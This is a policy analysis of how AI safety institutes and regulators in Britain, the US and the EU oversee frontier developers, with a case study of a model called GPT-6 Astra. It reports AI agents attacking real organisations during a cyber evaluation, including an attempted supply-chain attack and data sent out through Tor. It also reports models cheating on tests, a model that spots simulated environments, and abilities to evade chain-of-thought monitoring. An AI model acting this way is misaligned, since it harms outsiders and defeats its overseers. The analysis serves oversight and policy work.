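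Another difficulty is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had identified the targets as fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in reality. AISI was running further experiments on this, and pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

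AISI also looked at whether people could monitor Astra through its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra could follow instructions about the form or content of this reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would succeed. AISI had limited time and could not finish testing Astra as an agent.

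### What did OpenAI know and change before the release?

OpenAI almost certainly knew about the simulated attacks when it released Astra. The results are in a system card dated 3 September, and the card's change log does not list them as a later addition.

The card does not attribute any change in the model, its safeguards or its launch date to AISI's findings. The release did include a relevant protection, a monitoring system that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI describes this system as an extension of one it already used internally.

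The card does not show when AISI delivered its results, whether it recommended a change, or whether OpenAI made one without mentioning it. A longer internal report on safeguards informed the company's safety advisers and the leaders who approved the release, but OpenAI published only a summary, which does not explain how much weight, if any, they gave AISI's work.

OpenAI revised the card's alignment section on 9 September, and it now warns that a model that never misbehaves in a test is not necessarily reliable elsewhere. AISI's result illustrates why that warning is needed, but OpenAI did not name AISI as the reason for the revision. The card's overview still describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. AISI published a contrary finding on 28 September, and OpenAI updated the card again the next day without changing that description.

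OpenAI had reasonable grounds for releasing Astra. A clear instruction almost eliminated the behaviour, and the public version has safeguards that were absent from AISI's test. But OpenAI was relying on Astra's good behaviour and on monitoring of its actions to protect against unauthorised attacks, and AISI had raised doubts about both. OpenAI accepted the point about monitoring, and also found in its own tests that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It released the model anyway, arguing that Astra was more likely to respect restrictions in the first place. AISI's supply-chain test is directly relevant to that argument.

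The system card does not mention CAISI in its sections on Astra. OpenAI submitted the model to the US government's testing framework, but that framework does not require anyone to publish results. The public can therefore only partly trace whether and how the British findings affected a decision, and cannot trace this at all for the American findings.

### Has a finding delayed or stopped a release?

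There is no public example of an institute's finding delaying or stopping a release. None appears in the accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and NIST have given of this testing. It may have happened privately, since a company could postpone a launch by a week to fix a fault and never explain why.

OpenAI did delay Astra, but it gave other reasons. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. OpenAI acted after assessing that Astra might be critically dangerous, and after an incident in July in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* does not mention AISI or CAISI. OpenAI later attributed its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra to its own safety standards.

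The US government has interrupted releases in other ways, as with the export controls on Anthropic's models and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026. A research paper, not an evaluation by CAISI, reportedly prompted the export controls. In both cases, the pressure came from officials with powers or influence that a testing body lacks.

A lack of delays could also mean that the system works well, with institutes reporting faults early and developers fixing them quickly enough that no launch needs to be postponed. That may be what happened with the biological safeguards that AISI tested for OpenAI in 2025, where the work began about two months before the first launch. This explanation fits Astra less well, because AISI had too little time to finish its tests and OpenAI did not report a fix.

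### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI based its supply-chain test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. One had happened during its own testing.

On 25 July AISI began a routine evaluation in which AI agents had to break into three connected, simulated networks. AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the cyber classifiers. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

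Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of them, including an attempted supply-chain attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet, though OpenAI found no evidence that any outside system had contacted it. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

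AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began. CyberScoop reported that the data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. AISI stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August and published a blog post and a technical report the next day.

AISI had reason to expect trouble, because on 21 July, four days before the evaluation started, it had reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. He thought the attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" given that AISI had also switched off the classifiers. His criticism is fair, because AISI had a good reason to make the test realistic but could still have limited which sites the agents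 could reach and told the agents what they could do there.

AISI asked readers to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance", and it published two follow-ups in October. One described the security changes AISI had made and the work that remained. The other examined why Mythos 5 had attempted the supply-chain attack. AISI carried out these reviews itself, and no title or summary in its list of posts up to late October announces an independent review. Anthropic, which had its own incidents that summer, planned to work with METR on an independent review.

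The incident makes it harder for AISI to insist on deep access. In response, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Those are some of the conditions that make AISI's tests informative. A developer that wanted to restrict AISI for commercial reasons could now give a plausible safety reason. A month later, Anthropic declined to give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, but nothing in the reported explanation connects that decision to the incident.

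AISI's openness counts in its favour. It published an embarrassing account within a week of discovering the problem, as a monitor would want developers to do. It also named the models, while OpenAI's post referred only to "another lab". Developers can't easily argue that AISI is uniquely careless, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular, a private testing company, all reported similar failures at about the same time. But an institute that wants to judge others' safety practices should open its own to independent review, which would also have given AISI's findings more authority.

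### Who decides what the public learns?

In September 2025 the public learned about the government findings mainly from the companies that had been tested. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is only a few paragraphs long and sends readers to the companies' websites for the details. NIST did the same.

AISI acted more independently with Astra. Its results first appeared in a section of OpenAI's system card that readers had to find for themselves, but AISI then published its own account with the attacks in the headline. This shows that AISI can publicly criticise a named model from a company it depends on. However, OpenAI had disclosed the behaviour 25 days earlier, so the case does not show what would happen if AISI wanted to publish a finding that a developer wanted to keep secret.

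The confidentiality terms might settle that, but in their 2025 accounts the companies describe only the access in detail, and do not state whether a developer can read a report before publication, ask for cuts, delay it or block it. Ministers also have a say in what AISI publishes, and they may have diplomatic or commercial reasons for silence that are unrelated to the developer.

Some secrecy is necessary, because criminals could use a way past a safeguard if AISI published it before the developer had fixed it. Security researchers often use coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately, give the company time to fix it, and then publish. The prospect of publication gives the company a reason to act. In a September 2025 post, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this approach could work for AI safeguards. Neither company's account of its work with AISI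 mentions a deadline after which AISI could publish an unfixed flaw.

AISI could reveal much more without helping an attacker. It could publish when it received a model, how many serious faults it reported, and how many of those the developer had fixed by launch. Those three facts would have answered most of the questions about Astra.

CAISI is in a weaker position because by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research. In July, it and AISI had published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, which found that the model trailed the leading American ones at hacking. That finding was unlikely to offend an American developer or the White House. Critics fear that the White House could mute CAISI's findings, but they can't test this because the public can't see how CAISI handles unwelcome results about American models.

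### Can an institute criticise companies it depends on?

In its 2025 statement, AISI says its work on safeguards is meant to help governments understand the risks and to help leading developers improve their security. It thanks both companies for the access that made the work possible. Civil Service World calls AISI a "watchdog", but AISI relied on the companies' consent for this work, which a watchdog does not usually need.

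Anthropic has worked closely with government testers, communicating with them daily during important phases of the work and sharing its documented weaknesses and detailed content rules. People who solve problems together every day may come to trust one another, which helps them find faults but may make them slower to suspect a broken promise. A tester who has watched an Anthropic engineer work all weekend on a fix may be reluctant to report that the company released its model too early.

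Staff movement between AISI and developers can also weaken AISI's independence. Many of its senior staff came from the industry, but the greater danger comes from testers who hope to join a developer, because they have a personal reason to avoid offending it. Developers can offer far higher salaries than a government. AISI could reduce the risk by keeping staff away from tests of companies where they have recently worked or are applying for jobs, and by publishing its conflict-of-interest rules.

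The record so far does not suggest that AISI hides bad news. It has reported that every model it tested had vulnerable safeguards, that models cheat in its cyber tests, and that Astra attacked outsiders in simulation. There is also no clear evidence that AISI has lost access because of its criticism. It was testing new models two weeks after its post on Astra, though a minister named only Google's.

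Yet all of these criticisms are about models. AISI has reported that models behave badly, but it has not asked whether their developers should have released them. A company can respond to criticism of its model by agreeing, thanking the testers and promising to do better. If AISI found that the company had broken a pledge, it would be accusing the company's leaders, who would then have more reason to end the relationship.

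### Repairs and promises

The institutes have real influence over whether developers fix security flaws. A developer usually wants to fix a flaw once it knows about it, because the flaw could harm its customers and its reputation. The institute provides information the developer lacked, and the fix often takes little work. This was true of the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI spent a day fixing without needing to be threatened.

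Repairs can also help a company keep commitment IV, its promise to stop if a model's risks stay too high. Better safeguards reduce those risks, so an institute that helps improve them makes it less likely that the company will have to choose between breaking its promise and giving up the model.

Enforcement begins when the company has to choose between keeping a promise and, say, a quarter's sales or its lead over a rival. The company may already know about the risk, so more information from an institute will not necessarily change its mind. The institute would need to show that the company's conduct fell short of a particular promise, and someone would have to make breaking that promise worse for the company than keeping it. None of the repairs made in 2025 required this.

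OpenAI made a new promise in the Astra system card that could show whether the institutes' findings change what it does. It said it would not let its ability to monitor its models decline further "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that they behave well. AISI already measures some of the relevant abilities and could repeat its tests on the next model. But OpenAI did not publish the limit, so even much worse results would not prove that the company had crossed it.

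## Would legal powers make the institutes better monitors?

The European Union, California and New York have turned some of the pledges developers made at Seoul into law. Their officials can demand information that AISI and CAISI can only request, and can seek fines from companies that do not comply. In Britain, ministers, parliamentary committees and campaigners disagree about whether to create similar powers and who should hold them.

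### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act of 2024. The Act's duties for developers of these models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. The law covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

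The strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. To enforce these duties, the Act provides four main powers:

- Documents. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer.
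- Testing. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand technical access, including to source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work.
- Restrictions. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
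- Fines. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

A developer can be fined just for refusing access for an evaluation or giving misleading information. This is the largest difference from AISI, which a developer can legally turn away.

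The AI Office has less power before a model's release. Developers do not need its approval to launch, and the Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, so the Office may hear about it early. But the Office does not get the routine pre-release testing that AISI seeks. A model that a company keeps out of Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, is probably outside its authority.

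The Commission had held the power to fine AI developers for only four months by early December 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use that power. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and took two years to impose a fine.

### How the EU code turns promises into duties

The AI Act sets out developers' duties in general terms. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet them. Its chapter on safety and security covers much of what developers had promised at Seoul.

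| Seoul commitments | EU code |
|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before release, taking account of outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Assess risks before release, normally with independent outside evaluators |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Set measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached |
| IV. Do not proceed if the risk cannot be kept below the threshold | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable; otherwise take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model |
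| VII. Share details with the home government "as appropriate" | Give the AI Office the safety framework and a report on each model |
| No equivalent | Report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that do not sign must show the Commission in some other way that they comply with the Act. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

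The code removes several excuses that the Seoul text leaves open. A developer cannot easily claim that telling the AI Office about a model was inappropriate, because the code specifies what to send and when. But a developer can still skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early and found none.

The developer also still writes its own definition of acceptable risk, which makes a breach of commitment IV almost impossible to prove. Under the EU system, however, it must explain its reasoning to officials who can reject it, test the model themselves and order changes. The Commission only has to show that the company's leaders failed to meet a legal duty, not that they acted in bad faith.

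The public gains less from this than the AI Office does. Developers send their full reports to the Office in confidence, and the code calls for public summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. A campaigner who suspects a breach would often have to rely on officials to investigate.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

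These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and explains how far outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the Office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

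California's attorney general enforces the law and can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.01 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, so the embarrassment of a court case would probably matter more than the fine.

SB 53 helps monitoring mainly by making a company's own framework binding for as long as that framework remains in force. It does not give California a testing body or a right to examine models. In an early dispute, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and blamed ambiguous wording in the framework. The watchdog would have had no further recourse under the Seoul commitments, but in California it could take the complaint to a prosecutor.

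The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report dangers to the authorities. Their reports could reveal things that no model test can, such as what a company's leaders knew when they approved a release.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53, but developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

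Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A monitor that relies on these laws could lose them through a court ruling or an act of Congress.

### The British government's case for voluntary testing

Until recently, British ministers defended voluntary testing mainly by pointing to its results. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that Britain's access to frontier models before their release was "really, really unique". According to ITPro's *Reports*, he was willing to consider regulation to force testing if necessary, but cared more about public safety than about "obsessing only with the mechanism".

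This argument was reasonable while the access lasted, but within a month Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She was writing about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, and also asked whether developers had to report such incidents.

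Narayan took a firmer line on 12 October, promising to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists plans to consider stronger legal protections, improve the reporting of incidents and near misses, and support AI verification, which means checking claims about how companies develop and test their systems. It also quotes him telling developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

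Signatories had already promised that in commitment IV. More than two years later, a minister was still asking them to do it because he had no power to compel them.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, told ITPro in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans were tentative, with no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Even incident reporting might apply only to victims, such as hospitals and power companies. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street. He again asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help.

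Ministers have also argued that existing regulators can deal with AI. At least 13 of them have some responsibility for it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). But the three that gave evidence to MPs and peers in February, including the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator, have no power to approve or refuse a new AI product. They deal with what happens when somebody uses one. In a transcript published by UK Parliament, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told a committee that Britain regulates AI "only incidentally and not well".

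The regulators themselves wanted better coordination and more money, and did not ask for AI to be put under a single new regulator. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair said was equivalent to a 35 per cent cut. She said the Commission mostly had the powers it needed to deal with discrimination by AI systems but could not afford to use them fully. A new AI regulator could also lack the money to use its powers fully.

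### Should AISI become the regulator?

Supporters of new powers disagree about which body should have them. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, would make AISI the regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute and two parliamentary committees want a regulator to have the powers, and the most detailed of their proposals keeps that regulator separate from AISI.

Giving the powers to AISI has practical advantages. It already has experienced testers and working relationships with the developers. A new body would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, probably on lower pay than the industry offers. If AISI found a serious danger, it could act without having to persuade another organisation.

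But AISI would then be judging safeguards it had helped developers improve. Parliament could make AISI independent of the Cabinet Office, but that would not remove the conflict between helping companies and punishing them.

In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued for a dedicated regulator. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the regulator proposed in the institute's report would compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for their release and step in when it identified harm. The institute praised AISI's technical work but found it disconnected from regulatory action, so Britain could identify a risk without being able to prevent it.

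In September, a parliamentary committee reached a similar conclusion, starting from human rights. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for a single regulator for AI in general, with stricter duties for riskier systems. It covers discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, as well as models too dangerous to release. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, had earlier compared AI with medicines, saying that no developed country would leave them without a specialist regulator.

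On 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the proposal most relevant to the summit pledges. Its inquiry had opened the previous month with a day of hearings. According to the Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI and government officials.

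The developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But SCL, a British society for technology law, notes that the evidence showed companies using different safety thresholds and judging for themselves whether their models met them. Former staff also described contracts and financial incentives that discouraged people from raising concerns.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. The two that bear directly on monitoring are the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims. On access, the Committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that anyone will act if AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

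On verification, it wants developers of designated high-risk systems to back up their safety claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A significant change in a model's abilities, safeguards or use would lead to a new assessment. As SCL describes the plan, a separate regulator could:

- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
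- delay or prohibit a release;
- suspend a service whose risks cannot be controlled.

AISI would provide technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept. Giving ministers that decision would address the main weakness of commitments II and IV, which leave it to each company. If ministers set a limit, a regulator could check models against it, and a company could not avoid a breach by rewriting its framework.

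Ministers might set a poor limit, because they want investment as well as safety and may know less about a model than its developer does. But MPs can question a minister about the limit, and voters can eventually remove the government that set it, whereas neither group can do much about a company's internal threshold.

AISI and the regulator would also be less separate than they look, because the regulator would depend on AISI's tests, and AISI would often have advised the company whose safeguards it was testing. Using different AISI teams for advice and enforcement would help, as would having independent evaluators do more of the testing.

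A separate regulator would also need protection from industry influence. In her September letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, the prime minister's former AI adviser, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Parliament could bar the regulator's leaders from holding such roles.

The Committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Governments normally reply to committee reports within two months, so a response is due around mid-January 2027.

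### The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain may get some powers over developers sooner through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was not originally about them. The Bill tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. According to ITPro, it also brings data centres and managed IT providers under the rules and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

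Members of both Houses had already tried to extend the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* to AI. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of its definitions. In their explanatory note, they said they wanted to find out whether the Bill already covered generative AI models.

In the Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a power of last resort. Under the text in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, regulations could let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems they use, in an emergency. That power would help contain a disaster but do little to check whether a developer had kept its promises beforehand.

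The government tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October. Two published accounts of it differ in scope. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and to prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and consultation with the industry would follow.

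In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the power is much broader and would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused. She reasons that a developer could become a "critical supplier" under the Bill if an energy company or data centre used its model.

The two accounts are compatible if the clause gives ministers a broad power that they plan to use narrowly at first. Its effect on developers would then depend on the rules ministers write later. They could make power companies report AI incidents and require nothing of OpenAI, or they could give AISI a way to access OpenAI's models. Smith complained that Parliament would have little chance to examine so broad a power because the government had introduced it at the last main stage for amendments.

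Even on the broad reading, the clause would cover only part of what developers promised at Seoul. It belongs to a law on the security of essential services, so it would fit risks such as hacking and AI agents that escape control. It would be harder to apply to a model that helped someone make a biological weapon.

The Committee evidently did not think the clause had solved the problem. Its report, published a month after the amendment, still listed missing powers over access, incident reporting and unsafe releases. The Bill had reached the House of Lords by June, according to the list of versions in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. On 1 December ITPro still called it "upcoming", so it had apparently not yet become law.

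### What could the White House accord's auditors do?

The US federal government is trying a different approach, relying on the outside auditors that leading developers promised to hire under the White House accord of September 2026. Unlike CAISI's testers, these auditors could in principle see the minutes, security records and test dates that would show whether a company followed its own procedure for halting work.

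The companies choose and pay their auditors, and financial auditing shows the danger of this. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after Andersen had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect audit firms and restricting the other services they could sell to the companies they audited.

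AI auditors have no comparable law behind them. The committee that is due to start assessing companies' compliance by the end of January could do part of the board's job, but only if it sees the auditors' full findings and can publish its conclusions. An audit also needs a standard. If a company asks its auditor only to confirm that internal controls exist, a favorable report will not show whether a model was safe to release.

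A voluntary promise can still have legal effects. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that falsely claimed to have passed an audit might face a case. The same could apply to a developer that falsely claimed in public to have kept the Seoul commitments. But the Commission would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers in a way that mattered to them, which is harder than showing that a company missed a legal deadline.

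The accord is unlikely to lead to stricter federal rules while Trump opposes them. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes a September post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

### Would compulsion end candour?

A developer that fears a fine may tell testers less. Its lawyers might check every document before AISI saw it, and its engineers might stop mentioning problems that nobody had asked about. The repairs OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025 owed much to openness that would have been hard to compel by law.

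Other regulated industries suggest the loss need not be severe. British banks regularly give confidential information to the Prudential Regulation Authority, which can fine them. They do so partly because hiding a problem usually leads to a worse penalty than admitting it. A law could also set a minimum level of access and leave companies free to offer more. If AISI then criticised a developer, it would risk losing only the additional access, whereas today it risks losing all its access.

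Two leading developers have accepted binding rules in principle. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI supports mandatory national requirements, with independent assessments and rules for when development should slow or stop. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation in November, including testing, auditing and independent evaluators.

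TechRadar points out that rich companies can afford expensive tests more easily than smaller rivals, so OpenAI may benefit from the rules it supports. Its support is still evidence against the claim that any compulsion would lead developers to stop cooperating.

### Can a body that tests models also punish developers?

Some people who accept that a regulator is needed worry about combining it with a testing body. A company that AISI has just fined might not want AISI's staff in its offices helping to fix a safeguard. Developers are already wary of the EU AI Office for this reason.

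Britain deals with the problem in aviation by using two bodies. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash but does not assign blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. The law limits the release of some evidence, such as cockpit voice recordings, so that crews have less reason to fear an investigation.

The Committee's plan divides AISI and the regulator in a similar way, but the comparison works only if the law also controls what information they share. Developers would treat the two as one body if AISI told the regulator everything it learned, but the regulator would lose its best source of evidence if AISI told it nothing. A workable rule might require AISI to pass on test results that show a model exceeding an official limit, but let it keep faults confidential if the developer promptly fixes them.

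### Would developers skip a small market?

Britain has far fewer customers than the EU or the United States, so developers might respond to a demanding law by launching late or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU.

These figures only partly support the objection. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must have caused its 7 per cent. The EU's figure is four percentage points higher. That gap is a rough guide to the effect of the EU's stricter rules, though Europe also differs from Britain in other ways. If a British law had a similar effect, most models would still arrive on time.

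However, the harm from each missing model could be serious. Smith notes that OpenAI's tools had just helped to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. If a developer withheld its best model from Britain, British companies might be slower to find such flaws, while attackers elsewhere could still use them.

Britain could keep the burden on developers small by asking for documents they already prepare for the EU. Britain also has more leverage than its size suggests because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, even though its parent company is American.

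The more serious limit on legal powers is political. The Committee accepts in its report that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. If the US government ordered a company not to share a model with foreigners, the company would not disobey to avoid a British fine. It would probably stop selling the model in Britain.

### Would a law go out of date?

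Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, told MPs and peers that regulation could not keep pace with AI. The EU's threshold of 10^25 computing operations shows the risk. It counts only the computing used in training, so it could miss a model that, like o1, improves by computing more while it answers.

The usual solution is to put lasting duties in the law and the details in rules that officials can change more quickly. For example, Parliament could require developers to keep risks within official limits and leave AISI to recommend how to measure those risks. The EU has done something similar with its code, and the Commission can also amend the computing threshold. The Committee also wants regulation to become more flexible.

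Flexible rules bring back the problem Smith raised, since ministers can change them with little scrutiny from Parliament. They could tighten a limit after an accident or quietly loosen one to please an investor. Requiring ministers to publish each change and the reasons for it would make it harder to loosen a limit unnoticed. Ministers have a similar duty when they reject the Climate Change Committee's advice on carbon budgets.

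Being slow to change can also make a law better than a promise. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause by publishing a new policy. Parliament would have taken much longer to repeal a similar duty, and would have had to debate the change in public.

### How do the designs compare?

The table applies the five conditions for a national monitor (a precise standard, information, independence, an audience and a consequence) to each design. The entries for the two British proposals assume that Parliament passes them in full.

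| Design | Standard | Information | Independence | Audience | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Legal duties, with a detailed code | Documents and model access, mainly after release | Free of developers, but part of the Commission | The Commission and the courts | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; restriction or withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | The company's own framework, and reporting deadlines | Company reports and whistleblowers, but no testing | Elected attorney general | The attorney general, courts and public | Up to $1 million per violation |
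| White House accord | Depends on what auditors check | Potentially internal records | Weak, since companies hire the auditors | A committee due to meet by 31 January 2027 | None set by law |
| UK cyber clause | Depends on later rules | Possibly inspections and tests | Depends on who enforces it | Ministers and regulators | Possibly penalties |
| AISI as regulator | Could be set by law | Strong, including tests before release | At risk from its work with developers | Parliament, courts and public | Could include fines or a ban on release |
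| Separate regulator, with AISI as adviser | Limits set by ministers | Strong, if AISI can share its findings | Stronger, but reliant on AISI's expertise | Parliament, courts and public | Delay, prohibition or suspension |

Under existing law, the EU AI Office can test a model and impose a large fine, but tells the public little. California's attorney general cannot test anything, but watchdogs and journalists can read the documents a case would depend on. A British law could combine these strengths by giving a regulator the power to test models and requiring developers to publish their frameworks and the dates of their assessments.

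The designs would also have affected earlier disputes to different degrees. If SB 53 had been in force, Google's delay in publishing a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have violated it, and nobody would have needed to argue about what "public transparency" meant.

SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic's new policy, since the law lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, as Anthropic did. Only a limit that the company could not rewrite, such as the one the Committee wants ministers to set, would have kept the old promise in place.

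AISI ran out of time to finish its tests of GPT-6 Astra. The regulator that the Committee proposes could have delayed the launch until AISI had finished, or required OpenAI to explain why the simulated attacks did not change its plans. OpenAI might have had a good explanation.

Mythos 5.1 is the hardest case. A British law that applied only to models on the British market would not have covered it. A broader law could have required Anthropic to provide it, but Anthropic would have had to weigh a British penalty against the risk of angering the US government.
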